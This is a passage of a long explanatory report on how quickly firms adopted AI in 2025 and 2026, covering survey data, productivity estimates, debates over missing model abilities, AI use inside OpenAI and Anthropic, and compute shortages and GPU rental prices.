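Most firms have not got as far as that company. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees used AI in any part of their business, up from 17.3% a year earlier. The consultancy Kent Applied compiled these Census Bureau figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption has been speeding up, with about 70% of the increase between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 coming after the start of May.

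Comparisons over a longer period are difficult because the Bureau keeps changing the question. It first asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), but this change hardly affected the result.

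Surveys of similar countries produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) uses a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission.

| Survey | Respondents | Period | Firms using AI | Depth of use |
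|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | To 1 November 2026 | 25% | Not in this question |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |
| Ferrando and colleagues | About 6,000 firms in 12 countries | December 2025 | About 70% | 7% call their use significant |

One reason for the gap is that the Census Bureau counts each firm once, whatever its size. By its measure, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). In Willison's average of six surveys, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Use also varies by industry. In May it was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to the Census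 Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Workers also use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 41% of individuals used AI at work in November 2025, when 18% of firms said that they used it.

The 7% in the euro area is the most informative number in the table because it is about the same for small and large firms. This suggests that money and an IT department help a firm start using AI but apparently do little to make the use significant.

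Firms predict their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to use it within six months, and this proved about right by the end of June, according to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026). Lately they have underestimated their adoption. Between December 2025 and May 2026, at most 23% expected to be using AI six months later, and by November the share was 25%.

Records of use show more change than the surveys do. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. All five researchers work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They linked each organisation's account to its use of the product and, for smaller samples, to employees' job titles, the tasks in their messages and company finances.

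The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, the rise was almost fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using it more. That fits the idea that firms go on learning after they buy. But use accelerated in early 2026 in all groups at once, whether they had joined recently or two years before. If each firm had been working through its own long reorganisation, the newcomers should have lagged. A general improvement in the product or the models is a better explanation, and it suggests that the pace of integration depends partly on how good the technology is. (Tokens exaggerate the change to some extent, since a model that writes longer answers produces more of them for the same job.)

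Use was broad within the firms. In a sample of 1,764 organisations six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24% of the average firm's weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11%. Early-career employees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. More than half of users had the model help with documentation or technical writing in a given week. We can't tell from these figures whether a firm had changed how it works or was just writing the same documents faster.

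Firms that had adopted AI also already differed from those that hadn't. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with about $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies were more likely to adopt if they had spent heavily on management, marketing and administration, which economists treat as a rough measure of organisational know-how. But outside technology and research-heavy industries, that link was too weak to be sure of.

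### What the firms have gained

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. These results would fit either the low part of a J-curve or a technology that has little effect on most businesses, and a survey of executives cannot show which explanation is correct.

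In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of AI's effect on firms in general. They used surveys of about 12,000 European firms a year from 2019 to 2024, with 800 American firms for comparison. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate its effect. To avoid this, they matched each European firm with the five most similar American ones and treated it as an adopter if most of the five used AI. On this basis AI raised turnover per employee by about 4%, and employment did not fall.

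Large firms gained about 8%, medium-sized firms 4%, and small firms had no detectable gain. Spending an extra percentage point of a firm's assets on training added about 5.9 percentage points to the effect of AI, and spending the same amount on software and data added 2.4. Spending on organisation and business processes had no clear effect, which is odd for the theory because this category is the closest to what David described.

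I would not lean hard on the 4%, and the report's wider argument does not need it.

The statistical margin of error ranges from under 1% to nearly 8%. The matching may also reflect the effects of good management, because the researchers chose each firm's American counterparts partly by whether they innovate and monitor their own performance. Such firms would be more productive with or without AI. The survey question covered big data analytics as well as AI, and most of the answers predate capable AI agents.

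More recent comparisons are cruder and find less evidence of gains from AI. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity, on average, between firms that use AI and firms that don't, though they did find one among technology and research firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that large American companies with deeper adoption do not consistently have higher revenue per employee.

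### Liability, data and bans

Some delays are outside the control of AI product designers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm that has to answer for mistakes will often want a person to check the output, and the time this takes limits how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a letter. If AI writes it instantly but the doctor needs four minutes to check and sign it, the work is only 2.5 times as fast. A faster model would not change that. A more reliable one might, but only once the hospital and its insurers agreed to less checking.

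Regulators can delay the first use of an AI system. In medicine, for instance, a developer may have to show that a diagnostic system is safe before hospitals can buy it, and patient trials take as long as the illness does.

Access to data is a more ordinary problem. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, points out that a company's AI assistant must see only what the employee using it may see. If the company has never decided who may read which files, connecting the assistant could expose salaries or legal advice to everyone. Somebody has to set those permissions, and that is partly a political decision. Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services firm that stands to gain if deployment is hard, but the euro-area survey is consistent with this account. Firms that used AI little or not at all most often blamed a lack of skills, followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and then incompatible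 systems.

Costa describes six stages that a project has to pass, from choosing a model to producing a financial return, and argues that moderate losses at each stage leave few projects at the end. If 60% of projects passed each stage, for example, fewer than 5% would pass all six. But Costa's own rates are illustrative, so the model explains how a high failure rate could arise but is not evidence that it does.

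An institution can also forbid the technology. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Better AI tutors and cheaper chips can't get around such a rule during school hours. But rules can change much faster than working habits. New York blocked ChatGPT in its schools in January 2023 and lifted the block that May.

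### Whether agents and new firms can shorten the wait

Optimists reply that AI can do integration work, because agents can write the software that connects two systems, convert old files and draft new procedures. If so, the bottleneck should shrink as models improve.

The software company's experience with code review supports the reply fairly well. Once people could not keep up with the new code, automated reviewers took over much of the job within months, and reversals did not increase. The company did not have to wait for a new generation of staff, but it had to accept that people would read less of its code. A bank or an aircraft manufacturer might refuse to accept that.

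Reading and updating unfamiliar old code is the kind of integration work that agents ought to do well, yet up to April 2026 they had brought little measurable gain there. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can resolve a bottleneck as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. In an old organisation, a lot of that knowledge is in people's heads, and an agent cannot read it until somebody writes it down.

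Earlier investments can make integration cheaper, however. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American firms that offered remote work during the pandemic because of competition for workers. An extra 10 percentage points of remote jobs in a firm's hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its job adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 percentage points. These firms had already paid for cloud systems, security and technical staff to support remote work. Job adverts are an indirect measure, but the finding suggests that firms can build on earlier investments when they adopt a new technology. Those now paying to connect chatbots to their systems may find agents easier to adopt.

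New firms could avoid much of the problem, since they have no old routines to replace. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms founded around or after the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 used AI substantially more intensively. The 44% gain in the software company's newer repositories is consistent with this. New and growing industries were also the first to electrify, because they were building factories anyway.

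New firms cannot easily change economy-wide productivity quickly. If AI-based newcomers employed 5% of all workers and produced twice as much per worker as other firms, output per worker across the economy would be only 5% higher than without them. To have a larger effect, they would have to take customers from established firms. App stores have more new apps but no more downloads, which shows how hard this can be even in a market anyone may enter. In banking or medicine, a newcomer would also need a licence before serving its first customer.

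## Is slow adoption a sign that the models still lack needed abilities?

People who think AI models still lack needed abilities see slow adoption as evidence. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising around them. If a model could do a whole job as a person does, a firm could presumably take it on in much the same way, and most of the reorganisation that delays AI would be unnecessary.

### The model as a new employee

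Patel (2025) called talk of slow diffusion "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, before he put the point to Amodei. He argued that an AI employee should be easier to take on than a human one because it could read a firm's files and messages within minutes and learn whatever other copies of it had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model knows what it will get from the next. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasoned that firms would be willing to spend trillions a year on tokens if the models could do the work. He estimated that AI developers' revenue was about a ten-thousandth of what such models would bring in.

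Patel also quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responding to the claim that new technologies always take a long time to enter an economy. Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage it immediately, and adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. This is a good reply to the comparison with electrification, because a sufficiently able agent could work out where in a factory it would be most useful, as an immigrant engineer can and an electric motor could not.

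"Immediately" is too strong, though, because foreign-trained doctors often have to requalify before they can practise, however able they are, and an AI doctor would probably wait at least as long. People also bring a firm things that have nothing to do with ability, because they can sign contracts, hold professional licences and lose their jobs over mistakes.

Byrnes was writing about AGI, which Patel defines as roughly the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Patel used Byrnes's argument to conclude that today's models are not AGI, because AGI would spread quickly and they haven't. This conclusion is convincing, but few people dispute it, and it does not show that slow diffusion is an excuse. A model that cannot replace an accountant might still do a third of her work, and Patel's argument does not explain why her firm would use it for only a fiftieth. One of his readers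 objected that slow diffusion is a reasonable explanation when agents are good but not reliable enough to work alone.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work models can do, because competition can make the work very cheap. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year and models take over a fifth of their work, worth $6 trillion in wages. If competition drives the price down to 1% of those wages, the models' developers earn only $60 billion.

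### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important ability is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job. Developers normally stop changing a model's internal settings once they finish training it. The model can still use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but it loses what it learned there unless the software saves a note for later.

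By mid-2025, Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast that would tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that he could not give the model feedback and see it improve, as he could with an employee.

In a hypothetical example, a new human editor chooses the wrong clip 40% of the time in her first week but only 10% of the time after three months, while a model is wrong 25% of the time at both points. The model would do better in a one-week trial, but the person would be the better choice for a year's work. Tests that give a model a fresh problem each time, like the one-week trial, don't measure how much it improves with experience on the job. This may be one reason models can do so well in tests and still disappoint at work.

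In the December essay, Patel recalled a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and she will have a different small task next week. Training a separate model for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn each one from a few words of explanation.

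Patel also points to AI developers' spending on practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that developers would not bother with these if they expected models to learn on the job soon. But even if every model could learn Excel at work, it would be cheaper to teach it once, centrally, than to have each customer do it. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. He is probably right about the jobs, but Excel is a common tool, so spending on Excel lessons is weak evidence of what developers expect.

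Another reader suggested that practice in enough varied environments might itself teach models how to learn. If so, models that had practised in more environments should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training.

### Missing ability or missing context

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to an earlier version of Patel's argument in 2025. He agreed that models do not learn as people do, but thought they didn't need to. He argued that models are already good at inferring what someone wants from the material they are given, but that hardly anyone gives them enough. Lambert estimated that everything he had written for his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into some existing models' context windows, yet he had never tried giving it all to one. He expected such material to be handled better in 2026, with developers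 still working out how best to use it into 2027. On this view, the obstacle is mostly a product and integration problem, and a firm could remove much of it without waiting for a better model.

Memory and connectors have since spread much as Lambert expected. They help most with knowledge that somebody has written down. An editor who has watched a host reject 200 clips has a feel for what the host likes. A list of those decisions might convey much of it, but only if somebody kept one. Supplying context also uses compute. If a model processes 500,000 tokens of background for each of 100 requests in a day, that adds up to 50 million tokens, not counting its output. Providers can reuse some of that work between requests, but supplying context may still require a lot of inference even when it spares developers a training run.

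A reader of Patel's December essay pointed out that models were much less useful to programmers before agent harnesses such as Claude Code, which took serious engineering to build. Without such harnesses, the reader wrote, Patel would have been arguing that the best models were useless for coding. Other occupations may look hopeless for AI today because nobody has built similar tools for them yet.

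This weakens any argument that infers low ability from low use. It is hard to tell by how much, because the models got better at coding while the harnesses were also improving. Programming was also an easy case because a harness can test code faster than it can test whether a podcast clip is interesting.

### What Patel changed his mind about

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

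The models' progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade him. In about three years they went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions. He pointed out that they did this without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks that ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a developer mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and can test this by experiment. An AI that persistently tried well-defined ideas could therefore speed up AI research a great deal even if it had little research taste.

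Patel has thus withdrawn an important part of his December argument. He found it "super implausible" then that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. He now expects narrow progress in AI research to lead to general ability. He has also dropped his old timetable, which had AGI arriving in the next decade or two and allowed another five to ten years for human-level continual learning.

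In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded eleven days later, Patel stood by his view that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". His explanation of why firms do not use AI more today has changed little, though he has revised how long he expects the shortcoming to last.

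Others doubt that the gap will close so soon. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

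### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers provide a useful test of the missing-abilities view, because many other explanations for slow adoption do not apply to them. Their staff know what the models can do, can change the tools, and have unusual access to compute. For work that their staff still do themselves, missing abilities are a more likely explanation than awkward products or timid managers.

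Use there is anything but low. At the start of 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September. By mid-August the median was more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company's November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October figure at $2,400. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results from it, alongside the August figure from September:

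| At OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median daily use per researcher, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

At $2,400 a day, each researcher's use of the agents costs $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably runs the agents for less than the list price, but few other employers would consider paying anything close to that price.

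The researchers seem to value what they get from the agents. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but this one at least fits the way they work.

Researchers changed which tasks they delegated as the success rate rose from 23% to 46%, so the models did not necessarily become twice as good. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 22% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is about 23%. If 60% are easy, it is 46%, even with the same models. This is an extreme case, since OpenAI's models did improve between March and October, but The Rundown AI also notes that better delegation could explain part of the increase. If it does, even experts were still learning what the tools were good for,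 and some of the improvement came from diffusion.

### What the agents still cannot do

More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still ended in failure or needed a person's help. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, by Udinmwen's account. The 25% is the most telling number for the missing-abilities view. The people delegating this work were among the world's experts in it, and they had every reason to make the agents succeed. (Better serving code would also let OpenAI get more inference out of the same chips.)

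Agents make few of the decisions. In the September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens its agents produced, even though their use had grown in every category of research. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

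The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

A model can write nearly all of a company's code and still leave much of the work to people, as Anthropic's figures show. The company reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. But Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by The Rundown AI. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human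 supervision. In one case it found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The 26% is rough, because Anthropic weighted the tasks by the human time they would take and relied partly on Claude's own ratings, but it is still far below Claude's share of the code.

Research has accelerated much less than code-writing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times its historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident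 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it.

METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, a company whose AI writes nine-tenths of the code is moving about twice as fast, which is what one would expect if writing code was never most of the work. That is also a very large effect for a technology that most executives say has not improved their productivity.

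### Why other firms may not follow

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use their companies' models all day, even though the models fall short in many of the ways Patel describes. This makes it hard to blame low use elsewhere on missing abilities alone. An insurer that barely uses AI probably has some tasks that current models could already do.

Few of an insurer's tasks will suit the models as well as AI research does. Much of that research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, and a failed experiment usually wastes some computing time without harming a customer. Developers can also train their models on the skills their own staff need, while an insurer has to rely on the skills developers choose to teach. The Rundown AI points out that developers can use new models internally first. After Patel published his November essay, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real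 job in which he used AI all day. Jim said he had such a job himself and was not seeing what the essay described.

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the gains come from technical support. Its agents seem to do well at this work. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Many firms have a help desk, so this result may carry over to them better than the others.

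### Which shortcomings need more training

If adoption is slow because the models lack needed abilities, redesigning the product or the workplace will not fully fix it, and the solution may lie in training. This is a concession to people who worry about chips only for certain kinds of missing ability, though Patel's critics sometimes treat it as a general one.

When a model does not know a firm's pricing rules, the firm can supply them, as Lambert suggests. When a model is bad at a common skill, such as building a financial model, the developer can train it on that skill, which requires compute as well as experts to write the exercises and grade the answers. Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to the billions of dollars developers spend on such experts. Each new skill could make the model useful to another group of users, so a delay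 in training would directly delay adoption. This training would not help with the biologist's slides, because no developer will train a model for one laboratory's microscope.

For tasks like hers, models lack a way to learn from experience, and nobody knows whether giving them one requires a much larger training run or mainly a better idea. Patel now expects automated AI researchers to find a way. If Lambert is right that they will speed up the engineering without changing what models are, good ideas will become scarcer than engineers. Either way, testing ideas requires chips. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but it also had far more compute, and it expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

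Patel predicted in December that developers would release a weak version of continual learning in 2026 and improve it gradually, with competitors soon copying each advance. He also passed on Millidge's suggestion that agents could do different jobs and the developer could periodically combine what they had learned into a shared model. The developer would then need chips for that repeated training as well as for running the agents.

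## Is there enough computing capacity to serve the people who want to use AI?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was struggling to run enough agents, even though none of them could yet learn on the job. In late March, some of its heaviest users posted screenshots showing they had used up a five-hour allowance of Claude in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. These users had found uses for AI and wanted more of it than their monthly plans allowed.

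### Why flat fees fail

Lennart Heim's rule of thumb is that if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as much, they need close to 100 times the compute. Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts in May that the world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that rate, getting all the extra compute from new chips would take nearly four years. If better software cut the compute needed for each task to a tenth, capacity would have to grow only tenfold, which would take just under two years.

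Demand can grow much faster than computing capacity. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Newman's growth rate would add only about 35% to the world's capacity in three months. Revenue and compute need not rise together, and Anthropic could rent a larger share of the world's chips, but the gap between the two growth rates is very large to close in one quarter.

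Heavy users were not much of a problem for earlier internet companies. Heim's example is Google Workspace, Google's office software, where a heavy user costs Google little more than a light one.

In a hypothetical example, a $20 monthly AI subscription costs the provider $5 a month for a light user and $50 for one who uses it ten times as much. If one subscriber in ten is heavy, the average cost is $9.50 and the provider makes money, but if more than a third are heavy, it loses money. Raising the fee to $30 could make things worse, because light users would be the first to leave and each remaining heavy user would still cost $50. A usage cap avoids this by limiting how much any one subscriber can cost.

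Caps can also help manage demand at busy hours. Heim noted that inference peaks when people are awake, while training runs continuously. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak times, which suggests that the company was short of chips for only part of the day.

A developer can also take chips from research and development, which used around 60% of compute according to reports that Heim cited. Moving 20% of all its chips from research and development to serving would let such a developer serve 50% more customers, but would leave fewer chips for developing its next model.

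### How Anthropic and OpenAI rationed compute

Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks before the March complaints, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

None of this proves that Anthropic was out of chips, because a company that loses money on its heaviest subscribers has a reason to limit them even if it has chips to spare. Newman had better evidence of a physical shortage. He wrote that Anthropic's services failed "shockingly often", and that botched attempts to free up computing capacity had made Claude Code "dumber" at least three times, once for more than a month. A company with plenty of spare chips would have been unlikely to take that risk with its most important product.

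OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex was reaching 4 million a week. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote that OpenAI closed Sora to move compute elsewhere. He had also heard from several leading AI developers that they feared they had bought too little compute. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" the company was making because it lacked compute.

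Executives raising money for data centres have a reason to stress how badly they need them. Closing a product is more convincing evidence of a shortage because the company gives something up, though OpenAI may have had more than one motive. Newman listed video among the many plans that had distracted OpenAI from its main business.

OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, and Heim agreed that Codex offered more usage for the money than Claude Code. A programmer who reached Anthropic's cap could switch, and Newman noted that many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's coding tools, though he also mentioned improvements to Codex. To that extent, the caps hurt Anthropic's business more than they limited programmers' work.

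There was no such alternative to Anthropic's newest model, which the company had limited to about 40 organisations. Tunguz attributed the limit to security as well as capacity, so it is only partly evidence of a computing shortage.

While Anthropic was rationing access for its customers, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had chips it could not use. It had built a huge data centre called Colossus 1, but by Newman's account xAI was too minor a player to need it and was handing it over to Anthropic in May. A shortage of this kind can end as soon as two companies sign a contract, without any new construction.

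Renting more computing capacity at short notice was expensive for Anthropic. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. In a securities filing, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on costly short-term computing contracts. The loss was only about 3% of the quarter's $17 billion revenue, so Anthropic could afford to pay high prices for chips, at least for a while, to serve customers it might otherwise have turned away. Its revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but these figures don't show whether it was short of chips or of new customers.

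### What chips rented for

Rents measure scarcity more directly than caps do, but an owner's advertised price can differ a lot from what renters pay. Most large renters sign contracts of six months or more and negotiate the price privately. Smaller ones often rent by the hour, or "on demand". Owners usually keep the on-demand price fixed for months, so a surge in demand fills the machines before it raises the price.

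Several organisations publish prices, and they measure different things:

- SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 owners, renters and brokers about contract prices. It also helps to arrange rentals and sells its data, so it is not a neutral observer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range for the middle half of contracts.
- Ornn, a rental platform, bases its index on completed rentals. Tunguz quoted its prices for the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.
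- Akash Network (2026), which sells computing capacity, relayed median advertised prices from 69 providers.
- EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared completed rentals with advertised prices in the same week.
- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave "implied" prices, which may not match any of the others.

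The prices below are in dollars per chip per hour.

| Date | Kind of price | H100 | B200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.45–1.95 | | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2026 | One-year contracts | 1.50–2.05 | | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | Completed rentals | | 2.31 | Tunguz |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.00–2.70 | | SemiAnalysis |
| Late April 2026 | Completed rentals | | 4.95 | Tunguz |
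| August 2026 | Advertised | 3.38 | 6.22 | Akash Network |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 | | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied | 2.95 | 9.52 | EconoTimes |

In mid-October the advertised rental price of an H100 was 29% above the price in completed rentals. The two samples cover different owners and slightly different dates, so the gap isn't simply a discount. Anyone who compared March's contract prices with August's advertised prices would see a rise of more than 40% but couldn't tell how much prices had actually risen.

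The midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and B200 rental prices in completed deals more than doubled in about six weeks to late April. After that, price trends for the older H100 and the newer B200 seem to have diverged. Completed H100 rentals were only 4.6% more expensive in mid-October than 30 days earlier, while B200 prices were still rising steeply into the autumn.

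In the spring, the clearest sign of a shortage was that renters could not find chips at the advertised price. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in January and as sold out from February to April. The shortage did not show up in its composite index, which combines many kinds of price and barely changed, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March.

When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 of the older chips to rent, a small order, half the providers it asked had nothing available. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were so worried about future supply that they paid more than the current on-demand rate to secure it.

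Rents rose partly because of supply. According to SemiAnalysis, memory had become so expensive that some owners postponed or abandoned new clusters.

### Cheaper answers and dearer models

Renters were paying more for chips while the cost of doing a given amount of work on them was falling fast. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力* that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year, based on his firm's tests of chips and software.

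If people had kept giving the same tasks to models of the same ability, there would have been no shortage. Computing capacity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year. Some of the 13-fold fall in price reported by Epoch AI must come from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. But if better software alone makes each chip five times as productive at a fixed task, the world could do about 16 times as much of last year's AI work this year.

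People moved on to better models and much longer tasks instead. Newman was paying Anthropic $200 a month for Claude Code and OpenAI another $200 for a research agent. He expected both capabilities to cost $20 a month within a year if trends held, but he expected to spend more anyway because he would want the newest ones. He quoted Anton Leicht, who wrote that frontier capabilities had been getting more expensive for years even though older ones became cheap.

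Chips can be scarce even while most people and firms use AI very lightly, because a small number of heavy users can take up a lot of computing capacity. Newman estimated that an engineer's agents use as many tokens in a day as a casual user does in a year. If he is right, a million such engineers working every day would use as many tokens as 365 million casual users.

Dylan Patel expects compute to be permanently scarce. He argues that each new model can do so many more useful tasks that demand will always grow faster than supply. He might be right about what models can do, but a task uses no compute until somebody delegates it to a model. His firm wrote in the spring that Claude Code was still a "quirky side story" for many Fortune 500 companies. If companies take years to reorganise, demand could grow more slowly than he expects, even if models improve as fast as he says.

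Customers gave AI models more work in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price per token fell by 39% between October and November, so spending rose by only 8%, after a 40% rise in October. The article took the lower average price as a sign of fiercer price competition. But an average weighted by use also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider changes a price.

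These customers could buy 79% more tokens in a single month, so a lack of serving capacity probably wasn't holding them back much. But many of the extra tokens may have come from small models that need little compute. Someone who insisted on the best model could still have had trouble getting capacity that month.

### The late-November reversal

During the oversupply that The Information described in late November, some AI developers sublet servers they did not need. SemiAnalysis had already seen subletting in the spring, when chips were so scarce that even a small unused part of a cluster was worth a lot of money.

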